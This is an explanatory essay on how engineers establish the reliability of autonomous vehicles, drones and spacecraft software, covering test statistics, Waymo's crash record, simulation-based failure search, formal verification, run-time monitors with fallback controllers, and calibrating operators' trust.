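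How serious that is depends on the job. A rescue team may have years of records of where people went missing and in what weather, so it can draw up a reasonable profile of the conditions its aircraft will face, but an army cannot do this for its next war. Even the rescue team's conditions may change once the aircraft has done well, because coordinators may start sending it out in weather that used to keep it on the ground.

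### Testing each kind of situation separately

One reply to IDA's argument is to divide missions into groups, or strata, and test each separately. The team then needs to know the kinds of terrain but not how common each is. Once it has measured the detection rate in each, a coordinator can work out the expected rate for any hillside from its mix of terrain. If half the search area were wooded, 30% open and 20% shaded, the aircraft's rate would fall from 87.6% to 56.4%.

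However, the number of strata grows quickly. Three terrains with 59 trials each take 177 flights. If the team also separates three levels each of wind, light, temperature and visibility, it has 3⁵ = 243 strata and needs 14,337 flights. It has to choose the few conditions that matter most, and it will miss any that nobody thought of, such as a silver survival blanket.

### Carrying evidence over from earlier versions

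Engineers seldom start with no knowledge of an updated aircraft, because it usually resembles the one before it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important in claims about software and argue for treating the experts' confidence formally. One way to do this is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the part of an expert's opinion that the expert is prepared to defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

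Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the updated aircraft succeeds at least 99% of the time and will say nothing more. If the team wants to show a success rate of at least 95%, the worst case consistent with this opinion is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 99% and a 10% chance that it is just below 95%. After 19 successes in a row, the probability that the aircraft meets the 95% target is

(0.9 × 0.99¹⁹) / (0.9 × 0.99¹⁹ + 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 95%.

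The team therefore needs 19 flights instead of 59. If the engineer were only 70% sure, it would need 51.

The result depends on where the 90% came from. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9/10 chance that a ninth version reaches 99% if all eight earlier versions did. But someone must have shown that each earlier version reached 99%, which takes 299 flawless missions per version if there is no other evidence. The method therefore saves effort mainly when the earlier versions have already been in service for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a new product may differ from its predecessors in some important way, and that there is no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

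### Small samples in robot tests

Published robot tests in 2025 and 2026 have generally used too few trials to support claims of high reliability. In the Artificial Analysis humanoid test, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 70%. That is precise enough to show that it beat the runner-up, which had 43 successes. But ten successes in ten attempts at a single task show only that the model's success rate at that task is probably above 74%.

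XDOF's two-armed robot had an overall success rate of 41.2%, with a confidence interval of about 37% to 46%. The uncertainty is larger for a single task with fewer trials. If the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, its true success rate on that task could be from 33% to 67%. Even 30 successes in 30 trials would only support a claim that the true rate is at least about 90%, which is still too low for many factory jobs.

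When a company gives a success rate without the number of trials, nobody else can calculate the confidence interval. The 96% success rate at the Mercedes-Benz plants could mean 48 successes in 50 trials, with an interval of about 87% to 99%, or 960 in 1,000, with an interval of about 95% to 97%.

The effects of changes in lighting, objects or place are even harder to measure. The 61% is more informative than a rate from one familiar room because the Artificial Analysis test used new scenes. But several conditions changed at once, so testers cannot tell from the overall score which change caused a failure. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time in bright light and 80% in dim light, testers would need about 200 trials in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If dim light cut the rate to 50%, about 20 trials in each would be enough. Small tests can therefore reveal that a robot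 fails badly in dim light, but they can easily miss a doubling of its failure rate.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Safety requirements are usually much stricter than requirements for mission success. If the search aircraft may injure someone on at most one flight in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 flights without an injury to show this. Showing a 95% success rate takes only 59 trials without a failure. Each of those trials needs a hidden volunteer, though, while every ordinary flight counts towards the safety record.

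Aviation sets even stricter limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

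Developers can correct each fault as it appears and use a statistical model to project the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after programmers had removed bugs. By the model's projection, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

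Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. After the 40th failure in one military command system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

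The limit on what testing can show varies from system to system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, meeting the same target would take only 16 days of testing. A drone that processes ten pictures a second would not get this reduction in testing time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

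In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

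ln 0.05 / ln (1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If deaths occurred at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply drive their way to a demonstration of safety before putting cars on sale.

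Bishop (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that testers could count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so about a million miles would be enough, and seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. This makes the test practical, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that rarely scraped a bumper but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian could pass this test and still kill more people than human drivers do.

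### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. The project later became Waymo, which says its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They now add more than 4 million miles a week.

Waymo's driving record does not meet the conditions of Kalra and Paddock's test. The test requires one unchanged system and no deaths, and it uses a death rate for all American roads. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and combines every version of its software. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. The evidence about other serious crashes is much stronger.

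Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact with something and someone was hurt, whoever was at fault. It compares the total with police records of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It reports that its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If the human figure is exact, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 estimated for human drivers.

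In three cities the cars had no serious crashes at all, but these perfect records are not equally informative:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none if Waymo were only as safe as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

A car that was only as safe as a human driver almost certainly could not have achieved the Los Angeles record, but it could easily have achieved the Atlanta record by luck.

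The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so IIHS counted only the crashes it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

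The reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. This agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's result is due only to its choice of statistical method. However, both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

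Critics mostly question how far the result extends. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that severe crashes are few. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have little snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day. Its human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that insurers want reliable data on claims and repair costs before they price automated miles differently. IIHS complains that companies do not have to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but the others do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

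The mix of crashes also matters for Bishop's proposal. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. Driverless cars evidently have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, so their death rate is hard to infer from their crash rate. In Waymo's case the difference is encouraging, because serious crashes were further below the human figure than injury crashes overall.

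The hardest objection to answer is still that the software keeps changing. Waymo defends combining data from different releases on the grounds that smaller samples would have less statistical power, and that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. It uses a separate process to evaluate each new release before deployment. The combined record is therefore good evidence that the company has repeatedly produced safe software, but weaker evidence that its newest release is safe.

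A large fleet can test a new version quickly, though. If all of Waymo's cars ran the same release, they would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has such crashes less often than human drivers do. At 4 million miles a week, this would take less than a month. Showing the same for deaths, at Kalra and Paddock's rate, would take 16 months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then. In both cases, the public would be sharing the road with the new version before the evidence was available.

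None of these comparisons measures whether passengers reach their destinations. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. A taxi that stops halfway and strands its passenger still adds several crash-free miles to the record. To estimate the chance of a successful trip, an operator would need to know how many trips the cars began and how many they completed in similar conditions.

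## Simulation, formal proof and run-time monitors

Few operators have a fleet as large as Waymo's. A rescue team can manage 59 trial flights, but not the 300,000 it would need to show that its aircraft injures someone on at most one flight in 100,000. Engineers can partly make up for the missing flights by simulating them, proving that certain errors are impossible, or adding a monitor that takes over when the software is about to do something dangerous. Each method relies on assumptions about the real aircraft that someone has to check in another way.

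### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone and can run many flights at once. The simplest approach, Monte Carlo simulation, draws the conditions of each flight at random, which is slow when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability *f* with a relative standard error *r*, engineers need about

1 / (*f* × *r*²)

runs. For a crash rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of 20%, that is 2.5 million runs.

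Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for this. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) outlines the theory. If conditions *x* occur with probability *p*(*x*) in reality and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, each simulated failure under those conditions counts as *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) failures.

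Suppose severe gusts hit one flight in 1,000, and the search aircraft crashes on 10% of those flights and on no others, so its true crash rate is one in 10,000. The team simulates 1,000 flights, puts a severe gust into half of them, and sees about 50 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of that estimate. A simulation with gusts at their normal rate would need about 526,000 flights to be as precise.

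*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the simulated conditions do not cover the real ones well. If the aircraft also crashes when a low sun blinds its camera, and the team never simulates a low sun, the estimate will leave out those crashes. The standard error will still be small, so it will not reveal the omission.

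Engineers can also use software to search for the conditions that cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learns by trial and error which disturbances to add at each step of a simulation. The program receives a reward for causing a failure. If a run ends without one, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other. It also receives a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to look for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. Likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible, and engineers learn little from an improbable one, such as an oncoming car swerving into the vehicle's lane at the last moment.

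Lee and colleagues tried the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters for near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and found them in 18. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond to the first alert. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk in real traffic. They also did not show that the other 82 encounters were safe, because the search could have missed a near-collision.

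Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to run two systems side by side and search for situations in which only one fails. This could help after a software update, when, strictly speaking, the count of successful trials should restart. Engineers could search directly for situations that the new version handles worse than the old one.

### A search on a commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for driverless trucks, with support from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while perception errors shift the car's apparent position. They compared three ways of producing these errors: random errors, adaptive stress testing, and a method that generates patterns of error, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest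 together, and learns to generate more like them.

| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | None | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Learning from the closest calls | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

The 94.6% figure measures how well the program had learned to cause collisions, so the random runs are better evidence of how often the truck would crash. By the zero-failure formula, 2,000 runs without a collision support a claim that the crash rate is below about 0.15% per cut-in, if real perception errors resemble the simulated ones.

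The search that needed less computation found collisions that all followed similar patterns. The other method found more varied and more probable failures. Warner and colleagues judged four of its nine collisions unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. They attributed the other five to the planner, which engineers can improve.

All these results depend on the assumed perception errors. Along the road, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the car, so 2 m at 50 m. Warner and colleagues treat this as the worst performance a specification would allow, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. But their simulation drew a new error at each step, and a collision required errors mostly to the left. If errors are independent and equally likely to be to the left or right, ten leftward errors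 in a row will occur only about once in 1,000 tries. A slightly misaligned sensor could produce them on every drive, even if each error were small enough to meet the specification. Collisions may therefore be much more likely in practice than in the simulation.

### When simulated sensors differ from real ones

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulated and real driving using a small model car on indoor tracks, a comparison Warner and colleagues did not make for their truck. The researchers drove the car in reality, in simulation and in "mixed reality", in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor data. One driving system located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a route. Another used a neural network to turn camera pictures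 directly into steering and speed.

| System and track | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

An engineer who had only the simulation results would have wrongly approved the depth-sensor system and wrongly rejected the camera system on the difficult track. The samples are small, and a split as uneven as four to none would occur about 8% of the time even if the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in reality and in simulation. The five-to-none split on the same track is stronger evidence, because it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

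The researchers also traced the depth-sensor system's failures to perception, because the real car completed all eight runs when they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The simulated sensor had performed better than the real one. The simulated car also moved unrealistically, with a left turning circle 45% too tight, but this mattered less, since the simulated and real routes were close once the planner had the true positions.

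*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a failure that happens in reality, from false alarms, when a simulator produces failures that don't happen in reality. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, for example both how realistic the sensor data were and how the vehicle behaved. Researchers can therefore make simulated images more realistic without finding out whether the test results have become more accurate.

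Importance sampling cannot correct for a poor sensor model, because its weights adjust only how often each condition occurs. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driverless vehicles, said that a simulation can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. The rescue team could reasonably use a simulator to find winds in which the aircraft fails to get home, then check a few of them in flight. But the team should still hide volunteers in real shade to learn how often the camera misses people there.

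### What a proof covers

A simulator runs one case at a time, whereas a proof can cover every case in a mathematical model. Model checking provides such a proof for models with a finite number of states. The engineer writes the required property, often in temporal logic, and the software explores every state the model can reach. If the property can fail, the software returns a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Model checking is especially useful for programs in which several tasks run at once. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and ordinary tests may keep repeating the same few.

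Reachability analysis applies to continuous quantities such as position and speed. It calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach, given limits on its starting state and on disturbances. If the set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe within those limits.

Suppose the search aircraft is flying towards a cliff at up to 13 m per second. Its brakes take at most 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by at least 3 m per second every second. Its estimate of the distance is wrong by at most 3 m. The greatest distance it could need is

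13 × 0.5 + 13² / (2 × 3) + 3 ≈ 37.7 m.

If the aircraft starts braking when its estimated distance from the cliff is at least 38 m, it will stop in time for every combination of speed, delay and error within the limits. No number of test flights could cover all these combinations. But if a tailwind reduces the aircraft's deceleration to 2 m/s², it may need almost 52 m to stop and could hit the cliff, even though the proof contains no mistake.

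Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods are hard to apply to large systems, so engineers simplify the model or check only part of the system. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, add that these methods cannot verify some desirable properties, and that any change to the software may invalidate the proof.

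### The fault on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The operators gave it goals, such as photographing asteroids and running the ion engine, and the program made its own plans and carried them out.

Two years earlier, a group at NASA had used the model checker SPIN on part of the program's executive, the component that carries out plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work. The group spent about 12 person-weeks manually reducing roughly 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN then explored up to about 200,000 states within 20 seconds. The group found five errors, one of which was only an inefficiency.

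One error involved a task that was meant to check for changes and, if there were none, sleep until one occurred. If a change came after the check but before the task was asleep, the task missed the signal and stayed asleep. The group suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to stop the ion engine as planned, because two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The underlying error had exactly the same form as the one from 1997 but was in a different part of the code. The fault stopped the mission, but *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The operators ended the run with about 70% of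 the experiment's objectives complete.

More than 300 hours of system tests had not revealed the error. Nicola Muscettola, a member of the team, told the journalist McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If the flight had been just like those runs, the chance of the error would have been at most about 0.1% by the zero-failure formula. More likely, the timing of tasks differed between the flight and the ground runs. Havelund and colleagues say this timing is highly sensitive to the operating environment, including which other tasks are running.

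Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 model check had ended, so the check had not missed it. That check was also a trial of the technique and lacked the resources to cover the whole executive. After the flight, the group that had run it tried to find the error without help from the Remote Agent team. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997. Others built a model from those lines, and the model checker found the deadlock within a weekend. This is strong evidence that the technique can expose such errors, but weaker evidence that a routine check would have found this one before the flight, because the group already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where.

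The programmers quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers chose not to send it, because it hadn't been tested enough and the error seemed very unlikely to recur. The team prepared a contingency plan instead. Nayak and colleagues report that on 21 May Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for another six hours and completed the remaining objectives. The managers' choice seems sensible, because they understood the old fault and had a plan for it, while the correction might have introduced an unknown one.

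### What engineers can prove about neural perception

Remote Agent's programmers could say exactly what a task should do when a signal arrived. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which pictures show a person, so engineers cannot prove that a neural network recognises people, though they can prove narrower claims about the network.

The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular picture will change the network's answer. For a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the proof takes one line. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the score cannot change by more than

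ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Suppose a one-layer classifier scores a picture of the walker 2.0 above the threshold for "person", the absolute values of its weights add up to 150, and no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range. The score can fall by at most 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, so the classifier will still classify the picture as a person. Real networks have many layers, and verification software has to track the possible changes through all of them. Exact calculations are very slow for large networks. Faster methods use looser limits on the changes and may fail to prove a property that is true.

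A shadow can easily change a pixel by far more than 1%. The proof also starts from a single picture that someone has already labelled, so it does not cover a different person in different clothing and surroundings. As of January 2026, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, still described formal verification as impractical for a complete drone system and usable only for well-defined components.

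Engineers can prove what the rest of the system does if perception errors stay within a limit. The cliff calculation is such a proof, because it assumes that the distance estimate is wrong by at most 3 m. If the team tested that assumption on 2,995 representative approaches and the error stayed within 3 m on all of them, it could claim with 95% confidence that the error stays within 3 m on at least 99.9% of approaches. Given the proof, the team could make the same claim about stopping safely, as long as the limits on speed and braking also hold.

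Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (2022) that no single verification technique is enough and that engineers should combine several. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues caution in *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that an argument of this kind is useful only in its intended context. If all 2,995 approaches took place in clear air, engineers can't use them to estimate the distance error in fog.

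### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers may be unable to verify the complex software that normally flies the aircraft, but they can often verify a much simpler backup. In the simplex architecture, also called run-time assurance, a monitor checks the main software as it runs and switches control to the backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

Over the hillside, a backup controller might only brake. Reachability analysis determines when it must take over. If the monitor checks the distance to the cliff ten times a second, the aircraft can fly 1.3 m between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup once the estimated distance falls below about 39 m. Waiting until 30 m might leave too little room to stop. Beyond about 39 m, the complex controller may choose any route, however strange.

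Deep Space 1 had a cruder arrangement of the same kind. Either the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. According to Nayak and colleagues, this was important in convincing the mission's managers that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

Monitors also interrupt missions that would have gone well. Suppose the search aircraft fails dangerously on 1% of missions and succeeds on the rest. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous failures but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other missions. Every alarm ends the search and brings the aircraft home safely. In 10,000 missions:

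| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Successful search | 9,900 | 9,405 |
| Search stopped for a good reason | 0 | 90 |
| Search stopped by a false alarm | 0 | 495 |
| Dangerous failure | 100 | 10 |

The monitor reduces dangerous failures from 1% to 0.1% of missions, but it also reduces successful searches from 99% to about 94%. It stops 5.5 good searches for each dangerous failure it prevents, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

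Whether the monitor is worthwhile depends on how much harm the failures do. If a successful search is worth 1, a stopped one 0 and a fatal crash −504, as in the earlier example, the monitor raises the average value of a mission from −4.05 to 0.44. Without it, the aircraft should not fly at all. If a typical dangerous failure only breaks a propeller and is worth −3, the monitor lowers the average from 0.96 to about 0.94, and the team would be slightly better off without it. The monitor breaks even when a dangerous failure is worth −5.5, or −18.5 if a stopped search is worth −2 because the walker has to spend the night outside.

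A more sensitive monitor would prevent more crashes but also stop more good searches. A better monitor can reduce both crashes and unnecessary stops. In simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with the older system, and in another set of encounters it gave 52% fewer alerts. Near-collisions remained possible, partly because pilots would not accept a system that alerted them at every slight risk.

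The team can also make each false alarm less disruptive. If the backup only steers away from the cliff and then returns control, the aircraft may still have time to finish. If it finished after half of the false alarms, the success rate would recover to about 96.5%.

### Whether trust can rest on the simple part alone

Advocates of this arrangement can argue that the operator needs to trust only the monitor and the backup, because the monitor will stop the complex controller before it reaches a dangerous state and engineers have proved that the backup can recover from there. This reasoning is sound if the monitor has accurate information and the backup works in the conditions at hand, but either assumption can fail.

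The monitor may use the same faulty sensors as the controller it watches. Suppose 30% of the aircraft's dangerous failures begin with an error in its height sensor. If the monitor reads the same sensor, it may catch none of these failures but still catch 90% of the others. Dangerous failures would then fall only to 0.37% of missions, almost four times the expected 0.1%. The Ingenuity helicopter probably crashed because the sand had too little texture for its camera, and a monitor that relied on the same camera would have had the same problem.

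Independent sensors are a good answer to this objection. If a second height sensor let the monitor catch 80% of the failures it was missing, dangerous failures would fall to 0.13%. The sensors need different weaknesses, though. A second camera would add little in fog, while a radar altimeter could still measure the height. Each extra sensor can also raise false alarms.

A monitor may also detect a problem without identifying its cause. Leahy and colleagues write that neither run-time monitors nor methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can identify when a system's model no longer matches the system or its surroundings. They want methods to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of that envelope is wrong. For example, if the search aircraft sinks faster than its model predicts, it may have flown into a downdraught and should leave the area, but can continue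 elsewhere. Or the model may overstate the power of its worn propellers, in which case the aircraft will have the same trouble everywhere and should go home.

The aircraft can sometimes respond safely without identifying the cause. Landing at once on open, level ground would be safe in both cases, so a cautious designer might choose it as the response to any unexplained loss of height. But landing would end a search that the aircraft could have continued after a downdraught, and there may be no such ground within reach. The less a monitor can determine about the cause, the more of the mission the aircraft has to abandon to stay safe.

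A monitor only detects problems, so designers also have to provide a fallback, which can be faulty too. Chambers and colleagues describe a drone that received unreliable GPS and compass signals in 2020 and automatically switched to a mode that no longer held its position. The operator did not notice at first and lost control, and the drone crashed.

Their own simulated tests of another drone revealed a similar weakness. They used a human pilot's controls to interrupt an automatic take-off by switching the drone to a mode in which it should hold its position. All 20 runs failed when the switch came within the first second, 65% failed when it came between one and five seconds, and none failed when it came later. The failures between one and five seconds all occurred when the autopilot was still in an earlier flight mode. A pilot who took over immediately to prevent an accident would therefore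 have been more likely to encounter a failure than one who waited.

Engineers can verify a fallback more easily than the complex controller because it does less, and tests like these show them which moments to check. They need to verify the switch as well as the fallback, under every condition in which the monitor might use it. For example, a proof that the fallback can land the aircraft in winds of up to 10 m per second does not apply if a 12 m per second wind triggered the switch.

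With independent sensors and a verified fallback, the operator can reasonably base most of their trust in the aircraft's safety on its simple parts. These parts do not justify the same trust in its search, because a safety monitor does not intervene when the software mistakes the walker for a rock. Engineers can add monitors for perception, such as one that flags pictures too dark or blurred to search, and some systems also estimate their own chance of success. The coordinator could send people to recheck the flagged cells. For cells that the software reports as clear and empty, the coordinator still has to trust the complex part of the system, which engineers could not verify.

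## Matching the operator's trust to the system's ability

The coordinator cannot verify the software that reports a cell as empty, but can still learn when to believe its reports. An operator's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual chance of success. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that calibration depends on people being able to assess what the system can do.

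### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Both terms describe what operators do, so an overloaded coordinator can misuse an aircraft without trusting it.

In the earlier example, the search aircraft succeeds on 95% of flights in light wind, 60% in strong wind and 91.5% overall, and launching it pays only above 90%. Three coordinators with different expectations would get different results:

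| Expected success rate | In light wind | In strong wind | Average value per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% in any wind | Launches | Launches (misuse) | 0.15 |
| 95% in light wind, 60% in strong | Launches | Does not launch | 0.45 |
| 60% in any wind | Does not launch (disuse) | Does not launch | 0 |

The first coordinator's trust matches the aircraft's average ability exactly, but the coordinator still misuses the aircraft because that trust lacks what Lee and See call "resolution", meaning how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The third coordinator loses even more value by never flying the aircraft, although that loss is unlikely to lead to an inquiry.

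### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers measure trust in a machine by asking people how much they trust it, observing whether they delegate to it, or counting how often they take back control. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used both a questionnaire and a record of who was in control. In the study, 155 people steered a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. On some tasks, the screen first showed the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". The software calculated this rating for some participants and chose it at random for others.

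The researchers measured delegation by

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves),

which runs from −1 for driving entirely by hand to +1 for handing over completely. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.5.

Participants drove more by hand after poor ratings and delegated more after good ones, and they failed fewer tasks with calculated ratings than with none. But their questionnaire scores barely rose, and the increase was not statistically significant for the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or its reliability (p = 0.25). Improving the robot's driving raised both scores by at least one standard deviation.

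Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants may have based their questionnaire answers on the robot's driving rather than its ratings. The timing may also matter, because participants filled in the questionnaire after each group of four tasks. If accurate ratings raise trust from 5 to 6 on easy tasks and lower it from 5 to 4 on hard ones, the average stays at 5 even though trust is much better calibrated. A questionnaire after every task could reveal these changes.

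Delegation is an imperfect measure of trust too, because it depends on the stakes. Participants in this experiment began each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if they failed, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If driving by hand took 30 moves and always succeeded, it would leave them with 2 points. Delegating the whole drive would earn more on average if the robot succeeded more than 40% of the time. A participant who correctly expected the robot to fail half the time would therefore still have scored higher on average by delegating. This may be why participants kept using automatic control, though less often, after "bad" and "very bad" ratings.

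Takeovers are even harder to interpret. A driver may take the wheel because of doubt, boredom or an approaching exit. The backup driver in the Tempe crash was distracted by a phone and reacted too late, and a count of takeovers could not distinguish that inattention from confidence in the car.

The effect on failures was modest. The researchers report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and the 904 tasks they compared imply about 0.15. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight. Participants aborted more tasks when they saw a rating, so completed missions may not have risen as much as failures fell.

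### What raises and lowers trust

The timing of errors affects trust, but the measured effect depends on when researchers ask. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, measured trust repeatedly while people worked with a robot. Early drops in the robot's reliability reduced trust, but a questionnaire at the end of the run largely failed to capture this loss. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, likewise found that people show recency bias when judging a robot, giving too much weight to the latest events. A coordinator who has just watched three good flights may therefore think better of the aircraft than its whole record justifies.

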